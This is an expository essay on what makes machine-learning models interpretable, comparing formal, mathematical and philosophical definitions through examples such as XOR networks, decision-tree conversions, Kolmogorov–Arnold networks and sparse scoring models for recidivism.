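A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +7.2 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. With frailty as a second input, the best-fitting weight on vaccination is −6 points. Both models multiply vaccination by a weight, but a reader who took the first weight as the vaccine's effect would get the direction wrong. So even in a two-input model, explaining a weight properly requires knowing the model's other inputs.

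### Labels on a diagram

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* turns the idea behind decomposability into a formal definition. It treats a model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes stand for processes that turn some variables into others. A model then has three ingredients:

$$\mathbb{M} = (G,\; \mathbf{C},\; [\![-]\!])$$

Here $G$ lists the wires and boxes. $\mathbf{C}$ is a category, a collection of processes that can be joined together, such as ordinary functions. The brackets $[\![-]\!]$ assign a range of values to each wire and a process from $\mathbf{C}$ to each box. The same diagram can therefore describe many models, which differ in the processes assigned to the boxes.

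An interpretation is a separate object. It consists of a collection $\mathbb{H}$ of "human-friendly" terms and two maps into it:

$$\mathcal{I}^{A}: G \to \mathbb{H} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{I}^{C}: \mathbf{C}_G \to \mathbb{H}$$

The abstract interpretation $\mathcal{I}^{A}$ labels wires and boxes, for example labelling one wire "brightness". The concrete interpretation $\mathcal{I}^{C}$ labels particular values and processes, for example labelling 0 on that wire "dark" and 1 "bright". The subscript in $\mathbf{C}_G$ means that each value comes with its wire. Without the wire, 0.5 would be ambiguous, since it could be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. The two maps must agree where they overlap, and both are partial, meaning they can leave things unlabelled. An interpretation is complete when every wire and box has a label.

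The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, these determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. Every wire has a name, and its values have meanings. A 1 on the sprinkler wire means "on", and a number on the rain wire means millimetres of rain.

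In this framework, operations need no interpretation because the model itself specifies what each box computes, through $[\![-]\!]$. Someone has to supply an interpretation to give the boxes their roles and content.

A diagram of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can show its computation down to individual additions and multiplications. Words enter at the bottom and become lists of numbers. Several attention heads process these lists in parallel, each using learned matrices to compute further lists called queries, keys and values, and a feedforward network processes the result. The input wires are labeled with words, although some are word fragments with no clear meaning of their own. The wires inside the attention heads have no fixed meaning by default. The names "query" and "key" describe how the next calculation will use the numbers, not what the numbers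 are about, and the whole diagram would be the same for a transformer with random weights.

Researchers can label variables after training. The paper mentions evidence that individual attention heads sometimes detect grammatical features, and says that labelling a head's variables would bring the model closer to being interpretable. The definition therefore allows degrees of interpretability and doesn't count every network as fully interpreted.

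A weakness of this definition is that its formal conditions don't require the labels to be true, although they are clearly meant to be. The paper acknowledges that the definition is not fully formal because it leaves open what makes a term human-friendly. Someone could produce a complete interpretation of any model by labeling its parts without examining them, calling a neuron "sarcasm", for example, or by giving every box a label as empty as "a mathematical function".

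An optional extra condition in the paper would help. In what the paper calls a functorial interpretation, the human terms can be combined, and the meaning of a combination of components must match the combination of their meanings. In the staircase network, we can label $h_1$ "the number of switches that are up", $h_2$ "both switches are up", and the last step "the number, less two if both are up". Together these labels imply that the light is on when exactly one switch is up, which is correct. If we instead label $h_2$ "the left switch is up" and adjust the last step to match, the labels give 1 − 2 = −1 when only the left switch is up. The actual output is 1, so the new label must be wrong. The paper leaves this condition out of its main definition because the terms people use for most AI models aren't organised well enough to combine in this way.

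### Good terms at any length

None of this limits the number of labels, so a model can count as interpretable even when it is too large for a person to follow. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* accepts this. Under its definition, explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or at least convertible into them, and their terms should come from knowledge of the task. The survey concludes that the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable even if it would overwhelm a developer. It also counts deep decision trees and linear models with very many inputs as interpretable, as long as the inputs are interpretable, though it acknowledges that such models may lack simulatability, meaning that nobody could work through them in their head.

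Understanding one part of a system can be enough to explain what someone needs to know, and the size of the whole hardly matters. A bank clerk who wants to know why a decision tree with a million leaves rejected an application needs only the 20 or so questions on that application's path through the tree. Someone repairing the Linux kernel likewise needs only the module at fault.

The requirement about terms also excludes some systems. In source code, programmers give variables names that refer to files, users and memory, and write comments about what each function is for. A compiled program performs the same operations but loses most of those names and all of the comments, so the source code can meet the survey's definition while the compiled version fails it. The survey also lists image patches and visual concepts, rather than raw pixels, as understandable terms for images, so a lookup table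 from pixels to labels would presumably fail.

### Form and values

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as a person's ability to understand or approximate how a model works, and explainability as the ability to connect the model with existing knowledge about the world. Interpretability in this sense depends mainly on the form of the model's equation, not on the particular numbers in it.

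The physicists' main example is Newton's law of gravity. In standard units the constant $G$ is about $6.67 \times 10^{-11}$, but the law would be just as easy to understand if $G$ were 1. One can tell from the form alone that closed orbits are possible and that the force is proportional to $G$, which is why $G$ can be called the strength of gravity. The physicists make an exception for special values such as zero, which can remove a term and simplify the whole model.

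A model does not meet this definition automatically. Gambhir and colleagues rank simple fitted formulas as very interpretable and deep networks as barely interpretable. They concede that anyone can inspect a network's code, but compare understanding the network to predicting the output of a pseudo-random number generator, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Proprietary models that users can't inspect rank lowest. They stress that the ranking is subjective, because users decide what they can interpret.

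It follows that a trained language model and a random network of the same shape are about equally interpretable. They have the same equation with different numbers, and the exception for special values doesn't apply unless training sets many weights to zero. They would have to differ in explainability instead, since parts of the trained model may correspond to facts about language. This position is consistent, and it doesn't require deciding whether learning makes a network's structure clearer or more obscure.

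Still, the position is hard to reconcile with research on particular networks. A researcher who discovers an algorithm in a trained network finds it in the weights, and wouldn't find it in a random network of the same form. Gambhir and colleagues count this work as part of interpretability, so values must matter more than the example of $G$ suggests. The two networks for "if x then y else z" also show this, since they share a form but the hand-written one is easier to read. That is partly because three of its hidden-layer parameters are zero, which the exception covers, but its other values, all 1 or −1, help too.

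### Networks rewritten as trees

Many people would classify models more simply, by saying that a model is interpretable if it is a decision tree or a linear model. The trouble is that the XOR network can be rewritten as a tree. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$, so that $h_1 = \max(0, s)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, s - 1)$. Two questions then settle the output $y$:

1. Is $s$ greater than 0? If not, both units are zero and $y = 0$.
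2. If so, is $s$ greater than 1? If not, only $h_1$ is positive and $y = s$. If it is, both are positive and $y = s - 2(s - 1) = 2 - s$.

The tree has three leaves, 0, $s$ and $2 - s$, and gives the same output as the network for every pair of numbers, not just zeros and ones. It doesn't need a fourth leaf because $h_2$ can't be on while $h_1$ is off, which rules out one of the four possible on-off patterns. The tree tests a sum of inputs and two of its leaves hold formulas, so it is not quite an ordinary decision tree. For inputs of 0 and 1, a more familiar tree would test one switch and then the other, and would have four leaves.

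The method works for any network of ReLU units. Once we know which units are on, each one either passes its total through unchanged or outputs zero. For a network with one hidden layer, let $D$ be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The output is

$$W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 \;=\; (W_2 D W_1)\,x + (W_2 D b_1 + b_2)$$

where the $W$s and $b$s are the weights and biases of the two layers. The right-hand side is a linear formula in $x$, and it applies to every input that produces the same pattern $D$. Deeper networks work the same way, with one such matrix per hidden layer.

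In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) replaced a piecewise linear network with an exactly equivalent set of linear classifiers. They proved that the inputs sharing an activation pattern always form a convex region with flat sides, and that one linear classifier covers each region. They call a model interpretable if the features that define its decisions are explicit. By that definition, every piecewise linear network has an interpretable equivalent.

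*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that any neural network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. The paper's first version concluded that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of the black box is obsolete.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that a decision tree is interpretable at any size. With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ patterns, and the tree may need a leaf for each. Sixty-four units allow about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ patterns, and a digit classifier with 512 ReLU units allows about $1.3 \times 10^{154}$.

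In practice, inputs may produce far fewer patterns. Chu and colleagues recorded every pattern that the training examples produced in some small networks. They also trained versions of the same networks under constraints that favour zero or positive weights.

| Task | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
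| Telling ankle boots from bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Telling coats from pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

Chu and colleagues explain that the state of a unit in one layer depends heavily on the units before it. This is encouraging for small networks. But the number of patterns found can't exceed the number of examples examined, so it will always be low relative to $2^n$ once $n$ is large. They also consider the worst case, in which every training example has its own pattern. The equivalent model would then be a kind of lookup table with a separate formula in each row.

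As with the million-leaf tree, only one path through the converted tree matters for any one decision, but that path is hardly easier to follow than the network's original calculation. It has up to one question for each hidden unit. In the digit classifier, that means up to 512 questions, each about a weighted sum of 784 pixels. To answer them all, a person would have to compute the total for every hidden unit and check its sign, which the network already does to produce its output.

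Any ReLU network, even one with random weights, can be converted into a tree, so if being a tree were enough to make a model interpretable, every ReLU network would qualify. The conversion is harder to extend to transformers, because their attention heads multiply computed values together and so are not piecewise linear.

A translation in the other direction also exists. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee proved that a class of networks built from ReLU networks is equivalent to decision trees, and that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. Each question in these trees can be about a weighted sum of several inputs. Because the branches share parameters, twenty neurons can represent a tree with 1,048,576 leaves. A person would probably do better studying the twenty neurons than the tree. Whether a model is a tree depends on how its function is written down,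 and the same function may be shorter in another notation.

The survey's more permissive definition seems to admit even a random ReLU network that scores loan applications from named inputs. The definition allows any explanation that can be converted into rules, and such a network can be. The rules would involve weighted sums such as "0.4 times the debt ratio plus 1.7 times the number of late payments", which is not a term that lenders use. That doesn't seem to disqualify them, because the survey accepts linear models with very many inputs, and those are also weighted sums.

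### Parts that can be plotted

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, take a different approach by changing what the parts are. Where an ordinary network has a learned weight on each connection, a KAN has a learned curve, and its units simply add up the results:

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

Every $\phi_{j,i}$ is a function of one variable, so anyone can plot it and look at it. The inventors of KANs, who introduced them in 2024, presented them as more interpretable than ordinary networks for this reason. The name comes from a theorem that Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that any continuous function of $n$ variables, each between 0 and 1, can be written using only addition and continuous functions of one variable:

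$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=0}^{2n} \Phi_q\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)\right)$$

The theorem doesn't promise that the curves will be pleasant to look at, and the ones it guarantees can be extremely irregular.

The approach has advantages. In a KAN with only one layer, each curve shows the entire effect of one input, whatever the values of the others. A lender could see that the score rises with the age of an applicant's accounts for ten years and then levels off, which a single weight couldn't express. The XOR task also becomes easy to follow. Two straight lines pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ on unchanged, and a unit adds them to get $s$. One curve then rises from 0 at $s = 0$ to 1 at $s = 1$ and falls back to 0 at $s = 2$, so a single plot shows why the light goes off when both switches are up.

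With a second layer, though, the curves act on sums, which may not stand for anything people have a name for. Multiplication is a simple example, since it can be written as

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

A KAN can multiply two numbers using four straight lines and two parabolas. Each of these functions is familiar from school, but none of the plots shows multiplication, and a reader has to do some algebra to discover it. The plots show clearly what each component computes, but the reader still has to work out its role, as in any other network.

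A KAN can also have too many curves to inspect. With the same layout as the handwritten-digit network, it would have 784 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 406,528 curves, and someone who looked at one plot per second would need almost as long as with the original weights. Even if the curves were chosen at random, each would be just as easy to plot. People can read a KAN when most of its curves are flat enough to remove and the rest act on quantities people recognise, but the architecture doesn't guarantee either condition.

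### Sparse models

The strongest defence of trees and linear models rests on more than their class. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose arguments *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* discusses at length, wants high-stakes decisions about matters such as bail and loans to rely on models that are interpretable from the start, rather than on opaque models explained afterwards. If such an explanation were completely faithful, she argues, it would equal the original model, so there would be no need for the original. An explanation that is wrong in one case out of ten may be unacceptable when someone's freedom is at stake.

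Chu and colleagues' equivalent models illustrate the first half of her argument. Their linear classifiers match the network's predictions exactly, and together they are the network written in another notation. Whether they help anyone understand the network depends on how many classifiers there are and how easy they are to read.

Rudin's own examples are much smaller. One is a scoring system for predicting whether a person released from prison will be convicted again within two years, as an alternative to COMPAS, a proprietary prediction tool:

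| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The model then converts the total into a probability. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for violating a local ordinance, scores 2. So does a 45-year-old with six prior arrests, one for violating a local ordinance. Either person could check the total in a few seconds, point out a mistaken arrest record, or object that age shouldn't count. Another of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules and a default. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list performs as well as COMPAS. The list also makes its use of sex visible, so a court can decide whether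 to allow it.

These models satisfy every reading of decomposability. The operations are additions and comparisons, each line has a stated effect on the result, and the terms refer to things people in a courtroom know about. Their short length matters as much as their class. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* notes that people generally regard linear and rule-based models as intrinsically interpretable only under size conditions such as sparsity, meaning few nonzero weights in a linear model. Such conditions exclude the linear model with 10,000 active terms and the tree with a million leaves, which would both qualify by class alone.

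The number of remaining parts matters here, not their proportion. If 99% of the weights in a large language model were zero, ten million of every billion would remain, which is too many for anyone to read. "Small" therefore needs a limit, which presumably depends on the reader and the time available.

Sparsity can also reduce accuracy. In Chu and colleagues' tests on coats and pullovers, constraints that favoured zero and positive weights lowered the test accuracy of a logistic regression from 83.9% to 69.8%. The same kind of constraints barely changed the accuracy of a small network, from 86.8% to 86.7%, and made its decision features much easier to recognise as collars and shoulders. On ankle boots and bags, the constrained network was 99.9% accurate on new images and needed only three linear classifiers for all 8,000 training images. A person could print each classifier as a picture showing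 how much every pixel counts. This network is probably easier to understand than most decision trees with a thousand leaves, although it belongs to a class of models that people usually call opaque.

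## Philosophical accounts of explanation, transparency and understanding

An engineer who has every weight of a language model can calculate any of its outputs and still not see why the model produces them. Since the late 1940s, philosophers of science have debated what an explanation is. Even so, by several of their best-known standards, the engineer already has an explanation of those outputs.

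### Four ways to explain a network

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend this conclusion by applying four established accounts of explanation to a medical network. The network has 18 layers and sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time on test images.

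The deductive-nomological account, the oldest of the four, treats an explanation as a sound deductive argument with at least one premise that is a law or something like one. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. For the network, the premises are its architecture, all its weights, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that it selects the most probable category. Anyone could deduce from these premises that the network will classify this image as dense.

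The inductive-statistical account uses statistical laws, so the premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. For example, a BRCA1 mutation can explain a patient's breast cancer in this way. Applied to the network, this account answers the different question of why the network is usually right, by citing the training procedure and the images that the developers used.

The other two accounts are about causes. On the causal-mechanical account, people explain an event by describing the causal processes and interactions that led to it, as when two sound waves of opposite phase meet and cancel out. In the network, the image passes through the layers, and the units affect one another through the signals they send. The new mechanists explain a result by listing the entities and activities that produce it, from start to finish without gaps. A biologist explaining how cells make proteins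 would list ribosomes and RNA and describe how they bind and move. Someone explaining the network would list units and layers and describe how signals travel from the image to the classification. They could also describe the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and his co-authors see no need to unless the hardware turns out to affect the classifications.

None of these accounts limits the length of an explanation. If we replace one law in a deduction with a hundred laws that jointly imply it, the deduction becomes tedious but remains valid. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. If the thesis is right, the trade-off that engineers often describe between a network's accuracy and its explainability is really between accuracy and understanding.

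So these accounts are trivially satisfied by design. Every network, including the random network, has a deductive explanation of each of its outputs. Erasmus and his co-authors accept that many bad explanations will count as explanations, even those with irrelevant premises. Suppose someone explains why some salt dissolved by saying that salt dissolves in water, and then adds that hexed salt dissolves too. They say the remark about hexes makes the explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

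Some philosophers think that explanations are the physical mechanisms themselves, so every network would come with its own explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reject this even easier way to reach their conclusion, because people who call for explainable AI aren't asking for the mechanisms. This objection is surely right, but those people probably aren't asking for a deduction with millions of premises either.

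### Making an explanation easier to understand

According to Erasmus and colleagues, most recent accounts agree that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition that depends partly on the person. For Henk de Regt, for example, the theory behind the explanation must be intelligible to that person. Students can therefore give explanations they don't yet understand, and often do.

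On this account, interpretation is "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". A person starts with an explanation $E$ that is hard to follow, produces an easier one, $E'$, and shows how the two are related. Interpretability is the possibility of doing this.

There are several ways to get from $E$ to $E'$. One can replace an obscure variable $v$ with what it stands for, such as "radiologically white tissue". One can explain fewer cases. A network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number computes $|x|$, but for positive inputs the simpler $f(x) = x$ is enough. One can also replace the network's function $f$ with a simpler function $g$ whose outputs are close to it, for example by keeping this quantity small:

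$$\int_X \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

Finally, one can rewrite the same function in a more familiar form, such as a decision tree. Erasmus and his co-authors warn that understanding one form doesn't guarantee understanding an equivalent one, just as someone can understand an English sentence but not its translation. They also report that trees made to imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and that limiting their size makes them less accurate.

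The definition is weak because "more understandable" is only a comparison. When a random network processes an input, many of its units are off, so the full calculation contains many multiplications by zero. Deleting these terms leaves a shorter calculation that gives the same result and is slightly easier to understand. By the letter of the definition, this makes the random network interpretable, and the same argument applies to a trained language model with ReLU units. To rule these cases out, the definition would have to require an explanation that somebody can understand well enough. Erasmus and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding which features of explanations provide understanding.

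These accounts have mostly moved the problem from the word "explainable" to the word "understandable", but the move is still useful. If a law uses "explanation" in this sense and gives rejected loan applicants a right to one, every lender can supply it. If the law also requires the explanation to be one they can understand, it raises the questions of who must understand it and how anyone would check.

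The relation between $E$ and $E'$ also matters. Understanding $E'$ can help someone understand the network only if the two are connected, and a small difference in outputs may be too weak a connection, because $E'$, the easier explanation, could describe a process that never happens in the network.

### Which elements are relevant?

The hexed salt example suggests another approach: requiring knowledge of what is relevant. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who writes about computer simulation, did this in 2009 when he defined opacity, the opposite of transparency. Under his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person doesn't know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements (quoted in Creel 2020, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*).

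Humphreys's definition makes opacity a relation between a process and a person. The XOR network can therefore be opaque to a student at first and later become transparent to the same student without any change to the network. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some people instead use the word for a property of the AI system itself.

Whether a language model is opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant. If the relevant elements are its operations and weights, an engineer with the right file has access to all of them, and the only obstacle is the number of weights. But the model is opaque to everybody if the relevant elements include the roles of its components. The definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant, so anyone who applies it to networks has to decide that first, and it is the hardest question.

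Under an earlier, more specific version from 2004, a process is transparent if people can break it into steps, "each of which is methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with others". Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a human could examine every step. Creel replies that the difficulty is the number of steps, not their speed. A programmer can read the code and the log after the program has finished, but examining each step of a long program could take more than a lifetime. "In a bare sense", she writes, every program can be decomposed, since someone can always trace the path it took. But even a person who traced all of it might not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result.

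Creel therefore divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge about a program. She discusses image classifiers, but similar conclusions seem to hold for language models.

| Kind of transparency | What the person knows | XOR network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | Yes | Yes for the training algorithm, mostly no for what the model has learned |
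| Structural | How the code realises that algorithm | Yes | Only in the sense of having a map of the units and connections |
| Run | What happened in one run, including the hardware and the data | Yes, for anyone who watched the run | Partly, since engineers can record every value but can't easily tell how the training data shaped it |

Some faults are visible only through run transparency. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere, corrupting the data. Nobody could find such an error by studying the algorithm or the code, because both are correct.

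The division is helpful because people can know a lot about a network in one respect and very little in another. But functional transparency depends on which level of algorithm counts. "Multiply, add, apply ReLU and repeat" is also an algorithm, and every engineer knows that a simple feedforward network carries it out. Creel would exclude it because she asks for "high-level, logical rules", but this doesn't settle how high the level has to be. The only rule in the lookup table for 10-by-10 images is to find the row for the input and return the output written there. This seems as high-level as a rule could be, so the table is functionally transparent, although nobody could say what it does with most images.

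If structural transparency is knowing how the code realises an algorithm, it seems to require knowing which algorithm that is. This would conflict with Creel's claim that a person can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. Someone could have a map of all the components and connections without knowing the algorithm, but that would satisfy only the definition by parts. Creel herself says that such a map is not enough when the units are as tiny, simple and numerous as those of a deep network.

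Creel's account also accepts explanations produced from outside the system. LIME fits a simple linear model to a system's decisions around one particular input. For a patient diagnosed with flu, it might list sneezing, headache and no fatigue as the important factors. Creel counts this as a kind of functional transparency, while granting that the diagnostic system never builds such a linear model. The list may well help a doctor spot an absurd diagnosis. But it only shows what the decision was sensitive to, and the system could have reached that decision in many different ways.

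### When taking something apart explains it

None of this yet tells us when dividing a system into parts is worth doing. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave an answer in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He was interested in capacities, such as a factory's capacity to build cars, and in explaining them through simpler capacities and the way they are organised. For Cummins, such an analysis is more interesting the more it meets three conditions:

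1. The simpler capacities are less sophisticated than the one they explain.
2. They are different in kind from it.
3. The organisation that combines them is complex.

Explaining how a factory builds cars by describing its assembly line does well on all of these criteria. Each worker does an easy task that doesn't resemble building a car, and the factory produces a car because of how it arranges the tasks. Explaining that people speak French because a small French speaker lives inside their heads does badly on all of them.

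Surprisingly, a language model's matrices meet Cummins's conditions extremely well. Multiplying and adding numbers is far less sophisticated than answering questions in English and different in kind, and the organisation that gets from one to the other is about as complex as anything people have built. Yet a full list of the weights does little to help people understand the model, so the conditions do not measure how much understanding an analysis gives people.

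Researchers would much rather have an account like the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe of InceptionV1, an image network that learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies as steps towards detecting cars. Recognising a wheel is somewhat less sophisticated than recognising a car, but both are object recognition, and the network combines the three detectors in a fairly simple way. Cummins's conditions therefore rank this account below the one in terms of matrices, even though people learn more from it.

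The reason seems to be that an analysis meets the conditions better the more its organisation accomplishes, and the conditions presuppose that somebody can state this organisation. A manager can state how the assembly line is organised, but the only available statement of how the matrices are organised is the weights themselves. Cummins saw that the conditions tend to be met together, because the wider the gap between the simple capacities and the one they explain, the more elaborate the organisation has to be. People can probably follow an explanation across a very wide gap only in stages. If someone explains a car detector by wheel detectors, wheel detectors by curve detectors, and curve detectors by edge detectors, no stage is impressive by Cummins's standard, but each is short enough to follow and together they lead from edges to cars.

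The conditions are more useful for catching empty explanations. Suppose researchers find that a language model cannot translate without a certain group of components, and they name the group the translation circuit. They may have discovered where translation happens, but they have not analyzed the capacity to translate, because all they have said about the circuit is that it translates. The account improves when they say what each component does, provided that none of the components itself translates.

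### Conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to say exactly what counts as a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. They set four conditions, which exclude different things.

The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network and not the software around it. A chatbot also includes programs that choose words using the network's probabilities, and it may have access to tools. If someone explains a wrong answer by saying that a search tool returned nothing, that may be true, but it isn't a mechanistic explanation of the network. The condition also excludes explaining the system's performance by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering.

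The explanation must be ontic, meaning it refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but the aether doesn't exist. An account of a network fails in the same way if it relies on a "grammar module" that the network doesn't have.

The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks. It also excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", and bare appeals to general laws, such as "the metal rod expanded because metals expand when heated". Many everyday remarks about AI systems fail this requirement. "It said that because its developers want it to be polite" gives a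 purpose, and "it does well because large models do well" relies on a rough law.

Their most relevant example for the definition by parts is the explanation that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms. This explanation is ontic because the atoms are real, but it isn't causal-mechanistic because it contains no steps. "The model answers questions because it consists of matrices" also contains no steps. A list of components is therefore not a mechanistic explanation, however well people understand each component.

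Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions a test could contradict. The claim that a network "combines features in complex ways" fails this condition because no experiment could prove it wrong.

These conditions exclude many explanations, but they don't exclude any networks, because the full record of a network's calculations meets all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, under which the intermediate values in the explanation must closely match those in the model at every layer. This standard is much better than comparing outputs, and LIME's linear models wouldn't meet it. But the full record meets it perfectly, because it is a copy of the model's calculations.

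They are stricter about content, and their requirements for it distinguish cases better. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The staircase network from earlier, which turns a light on when exactly one of two switches is up, shows how to test these criteria. The label for $h_2$ was "both switches are up".

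- **Information:** $h_2$ is positive when both switches are up and zero otherwise.
- **Use:** if someone holds $h_2$ at zero, the output with both switches up becomes 2 instead of 0, and the light comes on when it shouldn't.
- **Misrepresentation:** if someone sets $h_2$ to 1 when only one switch is up, the output drops from 1 to −1. If the light needs an output above one half, it goes out, as it would with both switches up.

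A researcher who named a neuron "sarcasm" without examining it would have no reason to expect results like these. A neuron in a random network might correlate with sarcasm by chance, but removing that information could not hurt the network's performance, because the network performs no task. Requiring such results is a clear advance on frameworks in which labels can be attached to anything, though it tests whether a label is true, not how many labels a person can take in.

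A further problem is that explanations can meet the four conditions, or appear to, and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case in which two teams studied the same model and gave apparently valid explanations, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. The paper therefore sets out virtues for choosing between explanations. One of them is co-explanation, which is meant to reward an explanation $E$ for connecting several observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ instead of dealing with each separately:

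$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

This formula does not always favour a short algorithm over a pile of full records, one for each input. Suppose the observations are the outputs of a deterministic network on known inputs. The algorithm and the pile both predict every output with certainty, so all the probabilities are 1 and both explanations score log 1 = 0. The obvious difference is that the algorithm is simpler, but *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity and warns that they may rank explanations differently. The measures are the number of entities in the explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

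Even a simple explanation might be impossible to understand if it relied on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people can't learn. They conjecture that people can understand most of what is important in a network's behaviour, or, in a stronger version, all of it. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and leave the arguments for and against it to future work. If the principle is false, a mechanistic explanation could be valid and faithful but impossible for any human to understand.

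### More than one correct decomposition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each successful network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to uncover. They adapt an argument that scientific theories predict new observations so well that their success would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Networks also predict new cases very well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real in the world. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activity in every layer, it would be a strange coincidence for the network to be doing something else.

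This is a reasonable argument that there is something to find, but it doesn't show that only one description of it is correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that there may be several. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, or ask how the neuron fires and find a smaller mechanism of ion channels opening and closing. Both are mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Which one a scientist needs depends on their goal.

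The paper applies this to a puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, researchers get a shorter list of broad features or a longer list of narrow ones. Many see this as a flaw because they assume the network has one true list. If it doesn't, disagreement between settings isn't by itself a sign of failure. Researchers should instead judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

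Even the XOR network has two good descriptions, one in terms of its hidden units and the other as a small tree. Both are true, but the first makes it easier to predict what happens if someone deletes a unit, and the second makes it easier to work out the output when the inputs are fractions. However, two descriptions that contradict each other about the same step can't both be right, so a researcher faced with inconsistent mechanisms still has to find out which is wrong.

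If *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* is right about levels, then matrices are a legitimate way to divide up a network. They are the right parts for an engineer who wants the network to run faster, but not for someone who wants to know whether it is lying. Defining an interpretable model as one with understandable parts wrongly assumes that a division that works for the first purpose works for all of them.

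### Doing without a definition

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the search for a definition is itself a mistake. She thinks that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise her view, pursuing definitions treats making networks more transparent as the only kind of solution, when there are others.

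A bank worried about discrimination can test for it without looking inside the model, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the results. A hospital can likewise justify using a diagnostic system by running a trial and counting the mistakes. Some philosophers add that we face similar problems with human decision makers. Humphreys thought, similarly, that when scientists can't get rid of opacity in simulations, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error, treating part of the process as a black box.

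Lipton observes that the word "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas, which makes a single definition even harder to give. One person may mean that they can follow the calculation, another that the inputs have familiar names, and a third that the model comes with helpful pictures. If so, there may be no one idea for a definition to capture.

The sceptics have a better case than interpretability researchers sometimes allow. One model, which people cite to show the value of understanding a model, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. A tester could have caught this error without looking inside the model, by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall.

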